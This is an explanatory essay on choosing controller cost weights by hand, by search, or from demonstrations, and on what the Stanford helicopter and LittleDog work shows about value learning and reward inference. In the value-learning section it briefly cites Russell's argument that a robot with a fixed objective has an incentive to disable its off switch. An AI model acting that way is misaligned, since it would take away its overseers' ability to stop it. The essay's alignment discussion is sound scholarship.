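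Simulation is a better way to find out how wide the range of workable weights is. Researchers could start with a controller that flies well and multiply each of the 24 weights by ten, then divide each by ten, changing one weight at a time. That would give 48 new controllers for each trajectory. Running them all with a handwritten path and again with an inferred one would show which weights need careful setting, and whether the weights matter less when the path is better.

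## When is learning the weights better than tuning them by hand?

An engineer can set the weights of a quadratic cost by hand, have a computer search for weights that score well in tests, or infer them from an expert's demonstrations. The best method depends mainly on whether anyone can say how large an error is acceptable, and on how much damage a bad trial does. The Stanford group also learned weights for a walking robot and a robotic car, for which both factors were quite different than for the helicopter.

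### Bryson's rule

Hand tuning doesn't have to start from a guess. Hespanha, in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control*, recommends Bryson's rule as a simple first choice: set each weight to one divided by the square of the largest acceptable value of the quantity it multiplies. Every term in the cost then equals 1 when its quantity reaches its limit, whatever the units. For a helicopter, an engineer might start with limits like these:

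| Quantity | Largest acceptable value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 1 m | 1 |
| Velocity error | 2 m/s | 0.25 |
| Orientation error | 10 degrees (0.175 radians) | 33 |
| Control input, as a share of full travel | 0.5 | 4 |
| Change in input per step | 0.1 | 100 |

The largest weight is 400 times the smallest, although each row describes an equally serious departure.

The one-dimensional example from the discussion of LQR shows why the rule gives sensible gains. Let X be the largest acceptable error and U the largest acceptable input. The rule gives q/r = U²/X², and the LQR formulas give q/r = k²/(1 − k), so

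k = (U/X) √(1 − k)

The gain is therefore always less than U/X, so an error within its limit X never produces an input beyond its limit U. For example, with X = 1 and U = 0.3, the gain is 0.258.

Some limits are harder to state. The helicopter's cost function included accumulated orientation errors, with the old total multiplied by 0.99 at each step. Few people would guess the right weight for this total, but an engineer can work it out from the largest lasting error they would accept, which is easy to judge. If that error is 2 degrees, the total builds up to about 200 degrees, or 3.5 radians, and the weight should be about 0.08.

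The rule does not account for delays or mistakes in the model. If the engineer considers an error of 1 and an input of 1 equally acceptable, the weights are equal and the gain is 0.618. That gain made the error swing from side to side indefinitely when each input took effect two steps late. The engineer could not have predicted this from the limits alone. Hespanha says the rule usually gives good results but is often only the starting point for trial and error.

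That trial and error doesn't have to involve every weight. Hespanha's version of the cost multiplies all the input weights by a single number, ρ. Raising ρ makes the controller gentler without changing the ratios that Bryson's rule sets among the error weights or among the input weights. The Stanford team's flip took only about an hour of tuning and one later correction. When a problem has physical units and a simulator, hand tuning can be fairly quick.

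### Searching with test runs

A computer can do the trial and error itself. It picks a set of weights, computes the controller, tests it, records a score and repeats. Bayesian optimisation is a common way to choose the weights. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the most informative or promising weights to test next.

The score has to be separate from the cost that the weights define, since otherwise the computer could improve it just by making every weight smaller. Total squared error is a possible score for the one-dimensional example with the two-step delay. Starting from an error of 1, with no earlier inputs still to take effect, the scores are:

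| r/q | Gain k | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | Never settles |
| 2 | 0.500 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.358 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 6.7 |

The best ratio is about 8.4, and anything from 5 to 20 scores within 10 percent of the best, so even a coarse search would find a good one. In a model without the delay, the score would keep improving as r fell. Testing weights on the real system leads to ones that compensate for the delay, even if nobody knows the delay exists. Bryson's rule can't do this, and neither can a search in a simulator that leaves out the delay.

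But the computer might also run the trial in the first row of the table, which could crash the helicopter. The number of trials also grows quickly with the number of weights. Trying every combination of three values for each of 24 weights would require about 280 billion trials. An engineer who used Bryson's rule to set the ratios and searched only over ρ could cover a useful range in a handful of flights.

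*The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) gives an idea of the number of failures involved. It describes teaching a real four-legged robot to jump its front legs onto a step. LittleDog, which Boston Dynamics designed and built, weighs about 3 kilograms and has 15-centimetre legs. Before jumping, the robot shifts its weight backwards to unload its front legs. It doesn't clear the step if it shifts too little, and it flips over backwards if it shifts too much.

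The computer searched directly for the multipliers in the jump controller rather than for cost weights. The controller calculated the robot's backward shift from five quantities, including its forward speed and pitch, each with its own multiplier. After a jump that fell short, the computer adjusted the multipliers to shift the robot further back in similar conditions. After a backward flip, it adjusted them to shift the robot less, and after a success it left them unchanged. The search needed no model of the jump beyond the fact that a larger backward shift makes the robot pitch more.

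LittleDog climbed all three steps of the test course for the first time after 28 failures. The learning settled after 59, and the robot then climbed all three steps without a failed jump in 13 of the next 20 trials. Kolter and Ng report that this was far better than any jump they could program by hand.

Fifty-nine failures are tolerable for a small robot that can get up and try again, but the Stanford helicopter team could not have accepted nearly that many crashes. The team could have searched for weights in its simulator, but the simulator had not reproduced the flip controller's oscillation and would have given some bad weights good scores.

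### Twenty corrected footsteps

LittleDog is also the group's clearest case of learning cost weights from demonstrations. To cross rough ground, the robot first planned a route for its body and then chose footholds along it. Both steps depended on a cost function with 25 features. Twenty described the ground around a possible foothold by its variation in height, its slopes in two directions, and its highest and lowest points, each measured over squares of four sizes. The other five were a constant and measures of collisions, the distance from the foothold the planner would otherwise use, and the size and shape of the triangle formed by the other three feet.

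Bryson's rule would be hard to apply here. A pilot or an engineer can say that a 10-degree heading error is too much, but would find it much harder to name the largest acceptable variation in height over a square 2.5 centimetres wide, or to say how that limit should compare with the one for a square four times as wide.

A person can nevertheless look at the ground and point to a better foothold. Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, based their method on such corrections. They watched for bad steps and clicked on the place where the foot should have gone. For every other foothold within reach, the algorithm then tries to satisfy

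w·φ(chosen) ≤ w·φ(other) − 1 + ξ

where w is the list of weights and φ gives the features of a foothold. The chosen foothold should cost less than the alternative by a margin of at least 1. Without that margin, setting every weight to zero would satisfy every comparison. The slack ξ, which can't be negative, lets the algorithm violate a comparison at a price, in case the person made a mistake. Among the weights that do well on these comparisons, the algorithm prefers small ones.

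Two corrections show how this narrows down a weight. If the robot steps on a 30-degree slope and the expert moves the foot 3 centimetres to flat ground, then, ignoring the margin, a degree of slope must count at least as much as 0.1 centimetres of distance. If the robot later moves a foot 6 centimetres to avoid a 10-degree slope and the expert puts it back, a degree of slope must count no more than 0.6 centimetres. Each correction also compares the chosen foothold with all the others nearby. On the planner's half-centimetre grid, a 5-centimetre square contains about a hundred candidates, although neighbouring ones provide much the same information.

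The expert also drew one complete route for the body. The algorithm calculated the cost of a body position from the features of the ground near the four feet, so the route and the footholds provided evidence about the same weights. Collecting the route and 20 corrected footholds took about 10 minutes. The team trained the robot on terrain up to 8 centimetres high and tested it on terrain up to 11.7 centimetres high. The crossing times were:

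| Demonstrations used | Training terrain | Test terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Route and footholds | 31.03 s | 35.25 s |
| Footholds only | 33.46 s | 45.70 s |
| Route only | Fell | Fell |
| None | 40.25 s | Fell |

Two of these times differ in the 2010 account, but each new figure matches another entry in the table, so both changes are probably copying errors.

The footholds mattered most. When the robot learned only from the route, it fell even on the training terrain, which it could cross without any learning, so the wrong kind of demonstration can make a controller worse. Adding the route to the footholds helped mostly on the test terrain, where the robot otherwise took a long detour.

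Before developing this method, the team spent several weeks trying to tune a controller by hand. Kolter and colleagues write that none of those attempts could "significantly outperform" the learned controller and that many were substantially worse. This is strong evidence that learning saved time, but weaker evidence that it gave a better final result, because the wording does not rule out a hand-tuned controller that was about as good, and the team lists no crossing times for the hand-tuned versions. The weeks of tuning may also have taught the team which features to include.

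The learned cost function also worked outside the group's own tests. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, every team used the same model of robot, LittleDog, and ran its software on terrain the team had not seen before. Stanford was the fastest of six teams in the second phase, averaging 6.3 centimetres a second against a required 4.2. Its robot used the same slow walking gait throughout, so the learned cost function influenced every step. Stanford came second on speed in the third phase, but by then it had added a trot and special manoeuvres, and other teams crossed more terrains above the required speed.

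A competition result, like the helicopter airshows, depends on the whole system. The crossing times are more useful for judging the weights because only the demonstrations changed, but they cover only two terrains, with one time for each.

*Optimization and learning for rough terrain legged locomotion*, from another LittleDog team, at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that a simple form of inverse optimal control also greatly reduced the work of engineering the robot's cost functions.

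### Why planning costs were easier to learn

Unlike the helicopter's feedback weights, LittleDog's footstep costs determined where the robot should go. Separate software then moved the legs, checked for loss of balance and replanned if a foot slipped. A bad weight could send the robot over poor ground, but it couldn't make the leg controllers oscillate. The planner also rejected footholds that were out of reach or would make a leg hit an obstacle, regardless of the learned weights.

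The helicopter had no such layer between its weights and its controls. A safety pilot could take over, but a badly weighted controller could do a lot of damage first.

The two kinds of demonstration also differed. A pilot's flight reflects what the pilot wants, but also reaction time, mistakes in judging position and the difficulty of the manoeuvre. Someone who clicks on a foothold has plenty of time and doesn't need to move the robot's leg. The click can still be wrong, but it mostly reflects the person's judgement of the ground. Kolter and colleagues chose this method partly because specifying a good set of footsteps for a whole terrain would have been very hard, even for an expert.

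The weights also affect a route planner's result more than they affected the helicopter's. By 2008 the helicopter had a target trajectory that it could nearly follow, so many weights gave similar flights. A route planner starts with only a destination, so its weights determine whether the robot crosses the rocks or walks around them, and small changes to the weights can switch the route.

The robotic car was another planning problem. In their parking-lot work, Abbeel and colleagues argued that demonstrating a few good trajectories is often much easier than setting the trade-offs by hand. A driver can show the car how to cross a parking lot at a comfortable speed, and an engineer can inspect the path the learned costs produce before the car moves. With a feedback controller, the engineer instead has to test its response to errors, and a short test may not include the dangerous ones.

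Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) applied the same idea to Crusher, a large off-road vehicle. Their system learned from expert examples how to turn sensor data and prior terrain data into planning costs. This mapping is even harder to write by hand, since an engineer would have to decide from the sensor data alone how much a patch of vegetation or a slope should add to the cost. Silver and his colleagues also report difficulties adapting existing learning methods to a planner that keeps receiving new information as the vehicle drives.

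### What a quadrotor can learn from a hand-held flight

Researchers later applied inverse reinforcement learning to quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors. For some demonstrations in Michini's *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), a person carried a switched-off quadrotor by hand through the intended motion in a room with motion-capture cameras.

The algorithm divided each recording into parts and inferred a simple reward function for each part, which amounted to a subgoal, a state that the demonstrator seemed to be heading for. It found four subgoals, one at each corner, in a cluttered recording of a square path. It also found subgoals in a hand-held flip, and a quadrotor then flew the flip by itself. It found six subgoals in a 30-second drive with a radio-controlled car.

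Learning subgoals from a hand-carried quadrotor counts as inverse reinforcement learning on a real aircraft, but it doesn't set feedback weights. The motors are off while the quadrotor is carried, so the recording contains no control inputs from which to learn how to weigh position error against control effort. The subgoals serve the same purpose as the helicopter's target trajectory, and the gains that keep the quadrotor on course have to be set another way. Unlike pilot demonstrations, though, carrying the aircraft lets a person who can't fly a flip show what one looks like.

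Fu (2015), in *Using Machine Learning to Learn from Demonstration*, came closer to the original helicopter plan by applying the 2004 algorithm to the AR.Drone, a commercial quadrotor. The learned controller performed a manoeuvre similar to the demonstrated one, but only in a simulator. Quite different weights can produce nearly the same flight, so this similarity can't establish Fu's conclusion that the method recovered the unknown reward function. Neither thesis tested a real aircraft with feedback weights that an algorithm had inferred from a pilot.

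### Learning how noisy the sensors are

Learning did beat hand tuning in the helicopter's Kalman filter, whose variances describe how noisy each sensor is and how unpredictably the helicopter moves. Abbeel and colleagues learned the variances with expectation–maximisation, a method that repeatedly uses the current variances to reconstruct the helicopter's most likely motion over a whole recorded flight, then resets them to fit the errors in that reconstruction. The filter's motion model assumes that each acceleration stays the same from one time step to the next, apart from random noise. That describes a flip poorly, so the amount of noise the filter allows for matters a great deal, which may be why learning helped most in fast rotation.

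Choosing these variances is mathematically very close to choosing cost weights. Suppose a quantity drifts at random with variance q at each step, and a sensor measures it with an error of variance r. The best filter moves its prediction toward each new reading by a fraction k of the difference between them. The formula for k is the same as the LQR formula in the one-dimensional example, so with r = 10q, the filter's k is 0.270, the same as the controller's.

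An engineer can calculate the filter's q and r directly from a recording. The difference between one reading and the next has variance q + 2r, and neighbouring differences have a covariance of −r, because the same sensor error raises one and lowers the other. If the measured variance is 21 and the covariance is −10, then r is 10 and q is 1. This calculation needs no expert demonstration, and it gives the overall scale of q and r, which an engineer can't infer for cost weights from a pilot's behaviour.

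In *Discriminative Training of Kalman Filters*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues had already compared learned noise settings with a carefully hand-designed set on a commercial wheeled rover. The learned settings also performed significantly better there, and the computer found them quickly and without human help.

### Choosing a method

Hand tuning works well when a controller's errors have familiar units and its failures are expensive. Bryson's rule gives reasonable starting weights. The engineer can then change one or two at a time and stop once the controller flies well enough. Hand tuning makes even more sense if the target trajectory is flyable, because the exact weights then matter less. A demonstration can still help the engineer decide which weight to change.

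Automatic search is better when a test gives a clear score and the machine can survive many failures. It is also the best of the three methods at making up for an unknown delay or a wrong model, as long as the tests use the real machine. On an aircraft, an engineer could start with hand-tuned weights that are already safe to fly and let the computer adjust only one or two of them within narrow limits. This limits the possible improvement but reduces the number of dangerous trials.

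Learning from demonstrations helps most when people can recognise a good choice but can't put numbers on what makes it good. It also needs an expert whose choices aren't distorted by slow reactions or limited control, and some protection against bad weights, such as a planner that rules out collisions. Choosing footholds for LittleDog met all of these conditions, but setting the helicopter's feedback weights in 2006 met few of them. The team already had a good idea of what counted as a large error, the pilot's limitations affected every recording, and the weights acted directly on the controls.

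## Is the helicopter good evidence that machines can learn human values?

Value learning is the proposal that AI systems should learn what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, instead of having it written down in advance. In the helicopter work, a computer used recordings of a pilot's manoeuvres to fly them at least as well as the pilot had. This is fairly good evidence that a computer can infer what a person intends, because the later work recovered a path that the pilot intended but never quite flew. It is much weaker evidence that a computer can infer trade-offs, because engineers chose the weights by hand and many other weights would probably have produced good flights too.

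### What has been claimed

Stuart Russell and Lawrence Saul wrote *Technical Perspective* (Communications of the ACM, July 2009 contents page), the commentary that did most to present the helicopter as inverse reinforcement learning. Russell later became a leading advocate of value learning. The two give these reasons why ordinary trial-and-error learning would not work for helicopter aerobatics: it would cause far too many crashes, and the reward function is "not known even to the experimenters".

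The second reason is partly right. Nobody on the team managed to write down a flyable path for a tic-toc, so in that sense the experimenters didn't know the reward. But they had written the whole reward function for the 2006 flights, and in the later work they still chose the penalties for leaving the path. Russell and Saul describe the inferred reward as covering both the path and the penalties, which overstates what the algorithm inferred. They don't mention human values, and they conclude only that apprenticeship learning is "a plausible template for progress" on other difficult robotic tasks.

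In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) call the helicopter an early application that brought the field significant attention. They write that a pilot's "sophisticated preferences over 24 features were learned from recorded behavior data using IRL". This is wrong, because the 24 features are from the 2006 paper, in which the helicopter team reported that the algorithm's weights were often unsafe and that the team chose the weights itself.

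*A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) correctly reports that the helicopter team "had to manually tune the reward function for safety" and warns that other inferred reward functions may also need manual tuning.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) lists helicopter aerobatics among the impressive results of inverse reinforcement learning, citing the 2010 paper. The example fits the survey's own definition only loosely. The survey describes a loop that estimates a reward, computes a policy and repeats until the policy is close to the expert's. The 2010 trajectory algorithm lines up the recorded flights and estimates the path the pilot intended, without computing any policies. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), which Abbeel co-wrote, discusses the same algorithm under behavioural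 cloning, the direct copying of an expert, alongside a similar method for automating surgery.

The team's own publicity was mostly careful. Ng told Communications of the ACM that the usual way to design a flight controller had been to hire an engineer to choose its parameters, such as how hard to pull back on the stick when the helicopter pitches too far forward. The optimiser took over that job by computing tens of thousands of gains, but it computed them from weights that engineers had chosen, so some of the older work remained. The abstract of a talk on VideoLectures, *Reinforcement Learning, Apprenticeship Learning and Robotic Control* (2009), mentions reward functions that are "exceedingly difficult to specify by hand" and gives examples from helicopters, a four-legged robot and driving, without specifying which of the three had this problem. The description fits the four-legged robot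 best, because the team spent weeks failing to tune its costs by hand.

Russell's argument for value learning doesn't depend on the helicopter. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists his three principles: a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In his slides, Russell argues that a robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off switch, while one that is uncertain about the human's objective has a reason to leave the switch alone.

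The helicopter partly met the third principle but did not meet the second. Its controller minimised a fixed cost function and treated every weight as exact. The safety pilot could always take over by releasing a switch, but the controller did not represent the switch, and its cost function favoured neither a takeover nor continued automatic flight.

A reader might infer from the helicopter's success that machines can learn human values. Russell and Saul do not draw that inference, and it does not appear in the surveys' accounts of the helicopter.

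### What people supplied

The helicopter is stronger evidence that machines can learn human values if the computer worked out much of what the pilot wanted. The table shows what people and computers each contributed.

| Part of the task | Supplied by people | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Form of the equations, plan of the test flights | Coefficients and, later, local corrections |
| Cost features | The whole list | – |
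| Form of the cost | A weighted sum of squares | – |
| Cost weights | All the final values in 2006, and apparently later | Weights that the team often found unsafe |
| Target trajectory, 2006 | The whole path | – |
| Target trajectory, later | Manoeuvre, demonstrations, choice of the best flights, advice | Intended path and timing |
| Feedback gains | – | All of them |
| Test of success | Judgement of the pilot and engineers | Position and heading errors |
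| Protection from failure | A safety pilot | – |

The team had little left to infer in the part of the task where it tried inverse reinforcement learning. It had already decided which quantities mattered, which left at most 23 unknown ratios, and people set those.

For human values, the list of features is probably harder to get right than the weights. The helicopter's cost function contained nothing about people on the ground. If the wind had carried the aircraft towards a spectator, the cost would have been the same as for an equal drift over empty grass. The pilot surely cared about the difference, but the algorithm only adjusted the 24 weights, so it could not have learned this from any amount of recorded flying. The team dealt with this by having someone ready to take over.

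The team also relied on human judgement to choose the demonstrations. They could easily pick out the pilot's better flights because a skilled pilot and engineers can agree on what a good flip looks like. An AI system that learned from the public's behaviour would need a way to decide whose behaviour to learn from and which actions to discount as mistakes, and people disagree about both.

Failures were also easy to see. A helicopter that oscillates or drifts out of position does so within seconds, while the team is watching. The team could therefore correct a bad cost function without first knowing exactly what was wrong with it. If a system gives subtly bad medical or financial advice, its errors might go unnoticed for years.

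The flying is still impressive. Russell and Saul describe prior knowledge as crucial to the project and give the dynamics model as their example. The computer learned the model's numbers, but people fixed its structure from what they already knew about helicopters. People also fixed the structure of the goal, but there they supplied many of the numbers too, and the computer learned the rest.

### Flying well with the wrong weights

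Even if the team had used the weights from the 2004 algorithm and the helicopter had flown beautifully, that wouldn't have shown that the algorithm had found the pilot's trade-offs. The team found in the later work that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well, so a good flight would be only weak evidence that a particular set of weights matched the pilot's trade-offs.

A made-up example shows how weak the evidence from a good flight can be. Suppose that, before the flight, there is a 10 percent chance that the inferred weights are close to the pilot's, and that weights close to the pilot's produce a good flight 95 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of wrong weightings produce a good flight, seeing one raises the chance from 10 percent to 68 percent. If 60 percent of them do, the chance rises only to 15 percent.

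The one-dimensional example used throughout the discussion of LQR gives a less arbitrary measure. The pilot's true weights are r = 10q. An engineer designs a controller with a different ratio, and the pilot's own weights are then used to score it:

| Ratio r/q used in the design | Extra cost, by the pilot's weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 0% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 63% |

A twofold error in the ratio raises the cost by only 5 percent, because any cost curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. A tenfold error is much more noticeable. Good performance can therefore rule out very bad weights, so success with inferred weights would have been some evidence, but it couldn't have distinguished the pilot's weights from many similar ones.

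If it is enough to know each ratio to within a factor of two, the 23 ratios also contain very little information. A thousandfold range spans about ten doublings, so picking the right one for a single ratio takes about 3.3 bits. All 23 ratios take about 76 bits, roughly the storage needed for ten characters of plain text. Finding the right ratios can still be difficult, particularly when each wrong guess may destroy a helicopter, but 76 bits is far less information than a description of what a person values would need.

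Value learning and the helicopter work differ most in their assumptions about errors. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines its subject as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The main reason to learn the function is that people are unlikely to write down a good one, since "even small errors in specifications can lead to bad results". In the later helicopter work, moderate errors in the weights apparently led to good results. The helicopter therefore succeeded on a task where the problem that motivates value learning was mild.

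The helicopter gives some support to the view that learning human values is easier than theorists fear. If many cost functions produce acceptable flying, perhaps many approximations to human values would produce acceptable behaviour. But different cost functions worked largely because the helicopter had a flyable target trajectory. A system that maximises a learned utility function has no such path to return to, and it may find a high score far from anything it was shown. If the helicopter result generalises at all, it probably generalises to systems that stay close to demonstrated behaviour.

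Arora and Doshi recommend measuring the success of inverse reinforcement learning by comparing the total true reward that the expert's policy and the learned policy earn. They advise against comparing the inferred reward function directly with the true one, because rewards that differ in scale can produce identical behaviour, and rewards that differ in only a few situations can produce very different behaviour. Nobody knows a human pilot's true reward function, so the team couldn't have calculated these totals.

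The test may also leave out the few situations that matter. In calm air, a helicopter that starts on a flyable path rarely gets into a state where two sensible sets of weights would lead to different actions. But in the earlier hovering example, a strong gust led one set of weights to tilt the helicopter by 60 degrees and the other by 6. Human values present the same problem, because people's choices on ordinary days provide little evidence about how they would choose in an emergency.

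### What the helicopter did learn from its pilot

The reward also includes the target trajectory, which was more interesting than the weights after 2006. The inferred trajectory, with its rounder loops, captured an intention that no single flight had shown.

According to Abbeel and colleagues, the pilot agreed that the autonomous flights were better than his own demonstrations. This is some confirmation that the algorithm inferred his intention correctly, and researchers can rarely get it from the demonstrator himself. However, the pilot was judging the flying as a whole, so his agreement doesn't verify the inferred path in detail.

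The method worked because it included a reasonable model of pilots' errors. Combining flights reduces errors that vary from one flight to the next, but not errors common to all of them.

For example, suppose each flight typically misses the intended path by 1 metre in a random direction, and the pilot also habitually flies half a metre too low. Averaging five flights leaves a typical error of about 0.67 metres, and averaging a hundred leaves 0.51. Adding more flights does not separate the habit from the intended path, because both are the same in every flight.

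The team's advice about the manoeuvres was a partial remedy. One piece of advice was that a flip should stay in one place. No helicopter can flip without moving at all, so the algorithm treated this advice as a noisy measurement of the intended path instead of a strict rule. The noise level reflected how far the team trusted the advice, which let the algorithm weigh it against the flights and the dynamics model.

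Later work on value learning uses a similar idea. Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that the reward functions people write are "merely observations about what the designer actually wants". Their method infers the true objective from the written one and the environment it was written for, then plans cautiously in environments the designer may not have considered. The helicopter algorithm was much narrower, but it too treated a statement about the goal as evidence. This part of the work, which concerns the trajectories, is probably the helicopter's closest link to value learning.

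The hand tuning of 2006 was also a way of learning what someone wants, even though people did the learning. Abbeel and colleagues compared the controller with a pilot and corrected the objective. This has an advantage over a single pass through recorded data, because each test flight can expose an error that nobody had predicted. Realistic value learning might look more like this than like the 2004 algorithm.

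The corrections are harder to interpret, because different reasons for making them could produce the same flight log. The team may have raised the flip controller's penalty on changes in the inputs because everyone involved disliked jerky flying, or because the simulator had missed something about the real aircraft and a gentler controller was the simplest fix. The new weight is part of the goal if the reason was a dislike of jerky flying, but if it compensates for an error in the simulator, a better simulator would make it unnecessary.

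This matters if someone reuses the weight. On a helicopter with faster sensors, a penalty that compensates for delay would make the flying needlessly sluggish, and an engineer who mistook it for the pilot's preference would leave it in place. Inverse reward design tries to avoid this mistake by tracking the conditions under which the designer chose a reward. The helicopter team knew those conditions, and their code also contained that information.

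Finally, the helicopter's success is modest evidence that behaviour contains usable information about goals. Before this work, it wasn't obvious that a few imperfect demonstrations could specify an aerobatic manoeuvre well enough for a machine to fly it better than the demonstrator. For learning weights in particular, the group's four-legged robot is better evidence, because the demonstrations made a measurable difference there.

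### When the person makes mistakes

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume some link between what people want and what they do. The simplest assumption is that people act optimally. In fact they make mistakes, so an algorithm also needs a model of those mistakes, which it may not be able to learn from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, give this problem a precise form. They divide a person into a reward function, which contains everything the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains every bias and error. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function at all is compatible with the actions, given a suitable planner. For a pilot who flies a neat flip, the possibilities include:

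- a competent planner and a wish to fly a neat flip
- a planner that always does the worst possible thing, and a wish to avoid neat flips
- a planner that ignores its goals, and no wishes whatever
- a perfect planner and a wish to make exactly the stick movements that the pilot made

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible one may well be more complicated, since it has to describe real human biases. They conclude that an algorithm needs assumptions about how people err, and that it can't get these from any amount of observed behaviour.

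People rely partly on common sense to reject absurd explanations of the pilot's flying, such as a wish to crash, and they have plenty of it about what a pilot wants from a flip. More ordinary mistakes about what a person wants can be harder to spot.

Take the one-dimensional example again and suppose that the pilot's true weights are r = 10q, but that the pilot is short-sighted. At each step this pilot considers only the effort of the present input and the error it will leave one step later. The pilot therefore minimises r u² + q(x + u)², which gives a gain of

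k = q/(q + r) = 1/11 ≈ 0.091

An algorithm that assumes the pilot plans the whole flight will use the formula for an optimal controller, q/r = k²/(1 − k), and infer that r = 110q. The pilot then appears to care about position only one-eleventh as much as they really do. More recordings don't help, because a pilot who had those weights and planned the whole flight would give this aircraft exactly the same inputs as the real pilot.

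A controller designed with the inferred weights would fly exactly like the pilot. Its cost, measured with the pilot's true weights, would be 69 percent higher than necessary, because it would copy the pilot's short-sightedness as well as the goal. A computer that planned ahead using the true weights would use a gain of 0.270 and do what the pilot would have wanted with more foresight.

An experimenter could tell these two explanations apart by watching the pilot fly both the original aircraft and one in which every input is twice as effective. In the modified aircraft, the short-sighted pilot's gain would rise to 0.143, while the gain of a far-sighted pilot with r = 110q would fall slightly, to 0.087. But the test only separates explanations that somebody has thought of, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that others would always remain.

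Skalse and Abate study these problems more generally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which cites the 2010 helicopter paper. Partial identifiability means that a range of reward functions remains possible even when the assumed model of behaviour is right. Misspecification means that the model is wrong, and Skalse and Abate work out how far people can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes misleading. The short-sighted pilot is an example of misspecification, as is the wrong dynamics model for which Nguyen and Dao had to add an extra cost term.

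One way to get more information is to have the person help. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) describe a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what that reward is. They prove that a human who acts as if alone is generally not playing this game as well as possible, because teaching the robot about the reward can lead to a higher reward for both.

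The helicopter's pilot did something similar when he moved each control back and forth to provide data for the dynamics model. These movements served no purpose in flying the helicopter, and an algorithm that assumed they were optimal behaviour would have inferred that he valued the movements themselves. They were useful because the engineers knew why he was making them. He was teaching the engineers about the aircraft, but the same principle applies when a person teaches a machine about goals, and both must treat the person's behaviour as a lesson.

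Language models are now a more important test of reward inference than helicopters. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, then fit a reward function r to the choices. The standard formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If people choose A over B 73 percent of the time, r(A) is higher than r(B) by 1. The choice probabilities depend only on this difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. The scale is also partly a convention, because strong preferences with careless choices look the same as weak preferences with careful ones.

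Like the helicopter's trajectory algorithm, the formula allows for random mistakes but not for shared ones. If most people prefer a confident answer because they can't check whether it is correct, more comparisons will only reinforce the high reward for confidence. Someone has to suspect a shared mistake before correcting it. A developer can then ask experts or give people tools for checking answers, just as the Stanford team corrected for drift by telling the algorithm where a flip should be.

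Researchers have also tried to infer the reward a language model was trained on from the trained model itself. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes applying inverse reinforcement learning to models trained to produce less toxic text. The researchers' best inferred reward functions predicted human preferences with more than 80 percent accuracy, but they too found that different reward functions could explain the same behaviour.

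For some training methods the backward step is almost a matter of algebra. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the fact that a common form of training has a known best solution. If π₀ is the model before training, π the model afterwards and β a setting that limits how far it may change, then the reward of answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + c(x)

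where c(x) is an unknown amount that is the same for every answer to the prompt. With β = 0.1, an answer whose probability doubled has a reward 0.07 higher than one whose probability stayed the same. This works as well as it does because the developers know how training turns a reward into behaviour, at least when training comes close to its best solution. Nobody has a comparable formula for a helicopter pilot.
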